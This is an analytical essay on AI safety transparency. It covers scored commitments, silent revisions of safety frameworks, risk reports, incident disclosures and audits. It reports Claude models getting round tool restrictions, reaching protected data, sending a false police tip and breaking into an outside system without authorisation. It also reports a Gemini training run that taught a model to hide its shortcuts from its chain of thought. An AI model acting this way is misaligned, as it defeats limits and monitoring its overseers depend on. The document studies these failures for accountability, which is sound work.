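In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept them. The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes/no indicators, such as whether a company's bug bounty covers its AI systems. A company got a yes if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

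The average score was about 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework (%) | Wang and colleagues' score for the White House promises (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 80 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 83 |
| Meta | 21 | 67 |
| Google | 20 | 77 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 73 |
| Amazon | 18 | 67 |
| Nvidia | 16 | 50 |
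| Cohere | 8 | 43 |

The companies fall in a similar order in both columns, which is some evidence that the scores reflect real differences between them. The order may also just reflect who publishes most, since both teams relied on public documents. A score is close to meaningless without its criteria, however. OpenAI looks diligent in one column and negligent in the other because one team looked for some evidence of action, while the other looked for a risk-management system like a nuclear operator's.

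Some items were very easy to pass. All sixteen companies passed the item on joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to the same US government consortium. The average for watermarking and similar measures was 92 per cent, but companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. Among the eight that make either, the average was 84 per cent. Meta got its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues point out that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

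Scores of zero are also hard to interpret. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had never promised to publish evidence for most of the eight commitments, and a detailed account of their security could help someone steal the weights. Two researchers scored the companies separately, using yes/no answers, and agreed 76 per cent of the time before they discussed the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion, and that companies report on each one, for example after six months.

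### Counting silent changes

A score goes out of date when a company revises its framework. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. To learn what changed, a reader can compare the two texts line by line or trust the company's own account of the revision. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much companies' accounts leave out.

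Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks of all twelve developers that have published one, along with their changelogs and announcements. The collection has 43 framework files and nine companion documents. Some of the files are replacements that a company uploaded without changing the version number. In one, Meta deleted a few words from its framework's scope, so the framework no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable existing ones.

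Seven companies had revised their frameworks, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of the revisions. A change was *material* if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Rewording did not count. Zhu then checked whether someone who had read only the company's account would know about each material change:

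| Change to the framework | The company's own account | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Meta may now release a high-risk model if mitigations reduce the risk enough | Lists a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
| Microsoft will discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partly announced |
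| OpenAI no longer promises to keep enabling external research and government access | No mention | Silent |

The *silent revision rate* has two versions, depending on how one treats the middle row:

> Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
>
> Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework to version 3.0, and only nine survived without a material change. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 and strengthened four. It also added 26, which brings the total to 86 material changes. In its announcement, Anthropic identified 28 of these changes, referred only vaguely to 31 and omitted 27. The strict rate counts both the vague references and the omissions, giving (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67 per cent. The lenient rate counts only the omissions, giving 27 ÷ 86, or 31 per cent.

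Eight of the twelve revisions came with a published account, and they contained 392 material changes. Across those changes, the strict rate of silent changes was 64 per cent and the lenient rate was 30 per cent. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so it has no rate. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the two overall rates to about 71 and 43 per cent.

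The rates also depend on the unit of counting. The strict rate fell to 49 per cent when Zhu treated each section of a framework as a single unit. The method favours companies in one respect, because it counts a general statement of direction as announcing every change it covers. For example, version 3.0 dropped version 2.2's promise to delete model weights as a security measure of last resort. Zhu counted this change as announced because Anthropic had said that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", though few readers would have worked out from that phrase which promise had been dropped.

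### Mostly weaker?

Zhu found that 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This includes changes that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another; without those, the share is 70 per cent. The figure also excludes 173 new commitments, so it describes what happened to old commitments, not whether the frameworks as a whole got weaker. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, there would be about as many strengthenings as weakenings, but that would overstate the improvement because some new commitments replace firmer old ones.

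Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, they were silent about 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. So companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but tended to be vaguer about weakenings.

The result is inconclusive on the choice between prose and lists. Narrative accounts had a strict rate of 70 per cent and itemised accounts 61 per cent, but only eight revisions had accounts, three of them narrative. Labelling three of the eight as narrative at random would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

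Longer explanations did not help much either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and left two-thirds of the changes unclear, while Google DeepMind explained its 3.1 update in 358 words and had the lowest strict rate, 48 per cent. Zhu suggests that the number of separate items a company lists is what matters. Revisions with more items tended to have lower rates (a rank correlation of −0.58), but the correlation nearly disappears (−0.13) when one divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover.

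Only one format clearly worked: a *redline*, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its smaller revisions, which Zhu left out of the rates. Zhu traced one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and the redline marked all five material changes. Without the redline, the accompanying changelog and version history would have left two of the five unclear. However, a redline marks trivial edits in the same way as important ones and does not explain which way a commitment moved.

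The main weakness of the study is that language models did most of the coding. A version of Anthropic's Claude made the first pass with Zhu, and other runs and versions of Claude checked the codes. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules and settled the disputes. Two of the Claude models agreed closely with the final codes on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had announced a change. Their scores on the second question were about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

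Most of the disagreement was about the line between "announced" and "partly announced". When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate dropped from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate only moved from 67 to 64 per cent, so the strict rate is safer to quote. It would help to have human coders repeat the work, particularly because Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the most versions in the collection.

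Nobody has calculated the same rate for other documents of this kind, such as privacy policies, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually high. The rate also doesn't show that anyone meant to hide anything, because people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the individual promises that changed.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities got ahead of its security. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for restructuring the policy.

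The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

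The second reason was that governments had acted slowly, and the third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

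Anthropic also said it had decided against defining the future safeguards so that compliance would be easy. That would have been metric gaming, and the company deserves some credit for rejecting it openly. Instead it separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of goals that it calls nonbinding and will grade itself against.

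Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the old policy changed what Anthropic did. Making models resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons took work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes it would not have happened without something like the policy. He is less sure about the policy's effect on security. It drew effort towards a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, and he worries that this led Anthropic to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements. His account is an insider's example of the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, although he was also arguing for his own reform.

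Outside reactions were mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable.

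Anthropic had fairly good reasons for dropping promises it did not expect to be able to keep, but they don't justify leaving readers to find the changes. For example, it never mentioned that it had ended a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its security-audit commitments to a separate compliance document, in vaguer terms, and its announcement did not connect the two. SaferAI cited version 3.0 as an example of a transparent revision because Anthropic had explained its reasoning so fully. Zhu's count suggests that a long explanation can satisfy even careful readers who have missed many of the details.

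### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

Google DeepMind revised its safety framework in September 2025 and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Version 2.0 had set one danger threshold at a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 requires that the model has "been used" for this, and replaces the 2x example and the 2020–2024 baseline with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

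The "2x" was only an example, but without it a reader cannot tell whether 1.3 times the old rate would count. The baseline is also vaguer. Removing "can" may matter more than either change, because the new wording, taken literally, applies only after someone has used the model to speed up research. SaferAI found that the same revision removed other details. For instance, version 2.0 named three internal councils with a role in decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".

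### When a number comes too early

There is a reasonable case for removing numbers that companies adopted before they knew what to measure. Until June 2026, xAI's criterion for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty. This threshold was easy to compare and check, but it would not have reassured anyone who understood it.

Numerical requirements can also lead staff to do the wrong work. Anthropic's first policy called for a full assessment every three months. The company later extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to prioritise frequent evaluations. Karnofsky adds that when people think a requirement is unreasonable, they may comply with its wording but ignore its purpose. A threshold that forces a company to stop also gives the company a reason to decide that a model has not reached it, which is easier when the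 evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask what a convincing argument for safety would have to show.

This argument supports replacing a bad number more than it supports leaving a gap. xAI replaced its honesty figure with general criteria, and Google DeepMind replaced its number with a phrase, so outsiders lost a way to tell whether either company had exceeded its own limit. Google DeepMind's number can't have been hopelessly premature, because Anthropic adopted much the same one five months later. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework sets a threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

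Anthropic's number may not be stable either, since the company revised the corresponding threshold in its compliance document in June 2026 and again in July. But frequent revision does little harm if readers can see the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change, because they can then judge whether the company learned something or just found the limit inconvenient. A change from one vague phrase to another is much harder to judge.

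### California and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer that makes a material modification to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days, but it does not define a material modification. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to SaferAI, but in early 2026 it was still unclear what would legally count as a violation.

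The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must have a framework that meets set criteria, and must review it at least once a year. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

| | California | EU Code of Practice |
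|---|---|---|
| Who receives the revised framework | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days | 5 business days |
| What must come with it | A justification | A changelog of how and why it changed |
| List of every material change | Not required | Not required |

Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both sets of rules with a summary as vague as Microsoft's line about its update cadence. So far, revisions do not appear to have become clearer under the California law. The strict silent revision rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions published before the law took effect and 67 per cent for the five published afterwards. This is weak evidence because there were so few revisions, and the later rate may be higher because those revisions were more complicated.

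Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks may make them more careful to keep their commitments, but it may also lead them to make vaguer ones. A promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to finish testing before every release. SaferAI acknowledges that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability and regards this as the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide, but a company's lawyers are likely to see it as a risk to avoid.

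Anthropic has responded with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which promises a changelog as well as the justification that California requires. The changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But when Zhu collected the documents, the first three versions were no longer on the site that hosts them, so readers could not check Anthropic's account of what had changed.

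### Listing every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. An entry for the Microsoft example might read, "We now review this framework every twelve months instead of every six, which weakens the commitment." Meta's line about high-risk models already comes close to this and shows that a company can announce an unflattering change in one plain sentence.

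The proposal only requires people to agree on whether the wording of a promise changed and in which direction. This avoids the hardest problem with safety metrics, because they don't have to agree on how safe a model is, or even on whether a change was wise. Zhu's coders found a change and its direction much easier to agree on than whether the company had announced it. The proposal should also require little work from a company that knows what it has edited. The AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the Code, so it could calculate a silent revision rate for each of them without new powers.

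Auditors would benefit too, because an auditor who checks a company only against its current framework accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. A company could drop a promise in March and pass an audit in April, and the auditor's report would not show that the promise had existed.

Companies could still meet such a duty badly. They would decide which changes were material, at least until a regulator objected, and they could hide a serious change among many trivial ones. Changes that strengthened a framework in some ways and weakened it in others would cause disputes, and companies would have an incentive to call them improvements. Zhu's idea of attaching a redline would help with the problem of companies deciding what is material, because anyone could search the marked-up text for changes missing from the list.

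A list of changes also cannot make up for a framework with little content. Cohere's framework scored 8 per cent, and readers would learn very little about how Cohere handles severe risks even from a complete and honest list of revisions to it. If long lists of weakened promises bring bad publicity, other companies may make fewer specific promises. A duty to list changes would therefore work better if frameworks also had to meet minimum content requirements, which the EU Code has and voluntary frameworks lack.

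## Risk reports, system cards and accounts of incidents

In a safety framework, a developer promises tests and safeguards. The developer then uses system cards, risk reports and accounts of incidents to describe what it found. These documents are mostly narrative, and they are the best argument for prose in AI safety reporting because companies used them in 2026 to disclose failures that nobody had thought to ask about.

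### From test results to a release decision

A developer publishes a *system card* with a new model to describe how it tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers dangerous capabilities, breaches of the company's usage policy and *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a task without really doing it. It was also Anthropic's first card with a detailed alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

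Developers usually justify releasing a model by first comparing its test results with the thresholds in their own frameworks. If the results are clearly below a threshold, the developer concludes that ordinary safeguards are enough. If the results reach the threshold, or are too ambiguous to rule that out, the developer has to show that stronger safeguards work. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with its ordinary protections but Opus 4 with stricter ones, because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed them.

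Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses each danger in similar steps. The section on cyberattacks covers how an attacker might use the model, how the model compares with Google's threshold, how testers tried to get its best performance, and what outside testers did.

A *risk report* covers a company's models together, including those it has not released. Anthropic now publishes one every three to six months. The format grew out of a pilot by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who judged the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models acting on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

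Covering unreleased models matters because a model that runs only inside a company can still do harm. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that seemed more powerful than anything it sold and that it had no plans to release, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model that is never released gets no system card, and any fixed metric that counts releases would also omit it.

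### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages and deals with three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rates the first of these risks as "low" and supports the rating with eight numbered claims. The core of the argument, simplified, is this:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
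2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is expected to do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations is expected to do little harm.
5. If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic supports the third of these claims, for example, with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic thinks that each of these alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely".

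Whether that step is sound depends on how independent the four supports are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a model is misaligned, or 20 per cent, and that each support halves the odds. Four independent supports bring the odds down to 1 to 64, or about 1.5 per cent. If all four share a flaw that makes them count as only one, the odds fall only to 1 to 8, or 11 per cent. One flaw they might partly share is that models can behave well because they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument. A reader who doubts the rating can at least see which part of the argument to question, which would not be possible if a table gave only the rating "low".

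Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in February, and in August it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" that rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It raised the rating anyway because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, after senior staff had argued for and against the change. A fixed formula based on the claims alone would have left the rating unchanged. That is a reason to allow judgement, but outsiders cannot tell how heavily Anthropic weighed the incidents or what would lead it to lower the rating again.

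### Eleven months without filters

The report's most useful disclosure is about a lapse in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that block its models from helping anyone make such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there during that time. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the checks were too loose to keep out someone looking for help with a weapon. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged.

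Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything the contractors had typed. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also disclosed a second failure on the same platforms, which it had learned about from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview without its biological filters.

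If a regulator had asked every developer in February whether its most capable models ran with biological safeguards, Anthropic would probably have said yes in good faith, because its February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. A stricter metric, such as the share of traffic the filters covered, could have been wrong for the same reason. Now that Anthropic has described the gap, that share would be a good fixed metric for the whole industry, provided the definition of traffic includes contractors and staff. Kim and her co-authors defended voluntary sustainability reports on the same grounds.

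The Next Web notes that Anthropic also corrected its published rating of the risk its models posed in February, from "very low" to "low". A company that reported only a rating could have changed it without explaining that the old one was a mistake.

Readers can check some of this reasoning from outside, but the most important parts need access to the company:

| Anthropic's conclusion | What a reader can check | What needs inside access |
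|---|---|---|
| The missing filters were very unlikely to have raised real-world risk | Whether the counts of flagged transcripts support this | How many harmful chats the scan missed |
| Severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely | Whether the supporting arguments share a weakness | How the models behave when they do not suspect a test |
| The models do not meet the threshold for novel weapons | How the wording of the threshold has changed | Whether testers drew out the models' full abilities |

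### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic also publishes accounts of incidents between its regular reports. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data protected by a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies.

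Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Nobody listing indicators in advance would have included false tips to murder investigators. A general count of incidents would have included the tip, but given it the same weight as an incident involving a shortened web address. The narrative also shows that in most of the cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. A count would not reveal that tendency, which other developers can look for in their own models.

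Figures would show the delay better. If all developers reported when each incident happened, when they found it and when they told the people affected, readers could compare the delays without having to agree on how serious each incident was. Anthropic took even longer to disclose another incident than it did the police tip. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system in January, about eight months earlier. Anthropic had found the incident only in August.

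### The shortcuts Google's model stopped mentioning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. It was a small run that did not feed into any released model, according to the passage of Google's full report quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Three things changed over the course of the run:

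| What Google measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was cheating more, but someone who watched only the first figure would have thought that the penalty had removed more than half of the problem. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less often.

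This is a clear case of Goodhart's law. Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning were a useful warning sign until training rewarded the model for leaving them out. Google cited the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, if regulators required developers to publish how often their models discuss cheating, a company could lower the figure by training its models not to mention cheating, perhaps without realising it.

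But the disclosure depended on numbers. Google could show that the first figure was misleading only because it could also detect shortcuts by examining the solutions themselves. The prose described the accident and explained why the figures were set side by side, but without them it would have been a vague warning, rather like the one Anthropic had given in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic said there that it too had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, but gave no figures for how this had affected the models.

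The same statement contains a smaller example of the problem. During the training of Mythos Preview, a reward meant to encourage honesty led the model to add too many caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove this behavior and a related one.

Companies can also use prose to warn readers not to rely on a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the full results of tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for a financial crime. The model had often remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2025). A mandatory table would have forced the company to enter a number, which readers might have found reassuring. It would have been better to publish the number with the warning.

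### What a developer can leave out

The companies chose whether, when and in what form to make all of these disclosures. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October account, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave fewer details for the same reason. Those are decent reasons, but the omissions make the account harder to check.

In an unusual check for omissions in its August report, Anthropic gave a copy of its own model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The resulting review called the misalignment section largely faithful but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic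 published these criticisms and called them fair. The review acknowledged that a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but without the published criticisms readers would not have known how much the redaction mattered.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind after reading Anthropic's, because the company revealed so much that it did not have to. He approves only if Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot determine from the report alone.

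Length makes omissions and awkward facts harder to notice. Between February and August, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, it accepted that its models may give significant help to relevant attackers, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Both facts are in the report, but a reader has to connect them across 186 pages. Omissions are even harder to spot. Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's public roadmap of high-priority safety goals had no goal for alignment, which readers would notice only if they expected one.

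Developers also decide when to publish their reports where the law sets no deadline. In 2025, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan write in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an expert on AI governance called the report "meager". A late report may still be accurate, but customers have already started using the model by the time they can read it.

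### STREAM

One remedy is to specify what a developer must report about each test and leave the discussion to prose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template for developers to fill in.

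STREAM asks for the details that a sceptical scientist would want:

- what the test measures, and how that relates to a real threat
- how many questions it has and how the developer graded them, with an example
- which version of the model took the test, and with which safeguards
- what the testers did to draw out the model's best performance
- the score, with its uncertainty
- how human experts did on the same test, and who they were
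- what the developer concluded, and which result would have changed its mind

The number of questions on a test can change what a score means. Suppose a developer reports that its model got 62 per cent on a virology test and that experts averaged 55 per cent. If the test had 50 questions, the usual margin of error on the model's score is about 13 points either way, so the model might be better or worse than the experts. With 500 questions, the margin is about 4 points, and the model is probably better.

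Perhaps the most valuable question is which result would have changed the developer's mind. If a company says in advance that a score above the experts' would count as dangerous, it can't easily decide afterwards that the test was too easy. A rule like this would also have made the Haiku 4.5 results easier to interpret, though they fall outside STREAM's subject.

STREAM standardises only how developers report a test, so a company can fill in the template perfectly for a poor test. It also leaves out any test that the company didn't run or chose not to report. A perfect STREAM report on the February models would not have mentioned the missing filters, because no capability test would have revealed them.

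### Independent review and audit

Someone with access to the company might have found them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. They define four assurance levels so that readers can tell how much to trust an audit. The lowest involves limited access for a limited time, much like the outside testing that companies already arrange. At the highest, auditors would check continuously and would not have to assume that the company was being honest.

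METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the closest thing to such audits so far. In one, METR examined the section of the February risk report on automated research, where Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim and criticised the argument's rigour. METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about how they used the models and give them more finely graded answer options. It still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, because later evidence suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields.

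A company's conclusion can be right even when its report gives readers too little reason to believe it. A yes/no item on whether an outside reviewer agreed would have recorded a yes and left out most of what METR found.

Reviewers can also check what a company has redacted. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version and other material. It assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. Such a review addresses the worry that a company will use the exception for dangerous information to hide embarrassing facts, because outsiders can learn whether the exception was justified without seeing the information.

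Preparing for a review can itself uncover incidents. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It found the January case only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

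The reviews have had serious limits, however. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a company that can block a bad review has an advantage even if it never does so. METR expects different terms in future.

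Reviewers also miss problems outside the scope of their review. METR was reviewing the report on sabotage in March, while the filters were still off, but that report did not cover contractors seeking help with biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

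Most of these reviews cover a single company, so they are of little help in comparing companies. The main exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company could escape its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the redacted information from these companies was important to its conclusions.

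METR usually explains what access it had and what the company could redact, and those facts would fit a fixed format well. A short table could list the sections the reviewers covered, the internal material they saw, who paid them and whether the company could block publication. With such a table for every developer, customers and regulators could tell a light review of one section from a full audit before deciding how far to trust the findings.

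## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores every developer on the same 100 yes/no indicators, whereas METR reviews companies in depth, usually one at a time. It has had three editions since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies build other products on, so the index covers the most capable models as well as smaller ones such as IBM's Granite. The index measures how much a developer tells the public, and readers can easily mistake a high score for a sign of safety.

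### How the scoring works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the current method, which scores companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover how people access and use it. Each indicator has a rule and a sample answer, and a company gets either one point or none for it.

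One indicator is about the chips a company used to train its model. To earn the point, the company must state both the type of chip and the number, to at least one significant figure. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, published by the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, contains an answer that passes. Meta's answer for its Llama 4 model does not meet the rule:

| Company | What it disclosed | Meets the rule? |
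|---|---|---|
| IBM | 768 Nvidia H100 chips | Yes |
| Meta | 7.38 million hours of computation on H100 chips | No |

A reader can't tell whether Meta used 10,000 chips for a month or 1,000 chips for ten months. The year before, Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 of an older chip.

An answer can pass even if it is wrong or conflicts with the company's other answers. IBM also reported that training took 120 days and 832,102 chip-hours, but 768 chips running around the clock would use those hours in 45 days. There may be a simple explanation, such as long pauses or a run that began with fewer chips, but the rule doesn't require IBM to give one.

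For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to write reports on their own practices, and seven did. The team wrote reports for six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so people had to check everything.

Two researchers then scored each company separately and agreed on 89 per cent of the 1,300 decisions, compared with 76 per cent for the White House promises. Agreement was probably higher for the index because its rules specify what counts as an answer.

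Companies can contest their scores. Each received a draft and had a week to respond, though many discussions lasted longer. On average, companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

### Three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the evidence | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
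| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' own reports, six by the team | 41 | 95 |

According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from information that companies disclosed during the scoring process. The average company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. If each of these disclosures earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, only four points higher than in 2023. New criteria cannot explain the rise, because the first two editions used the same indicators.

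Some of the new disclosures were slight. Several companies clarified that they had used no human labour to create training data. Others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

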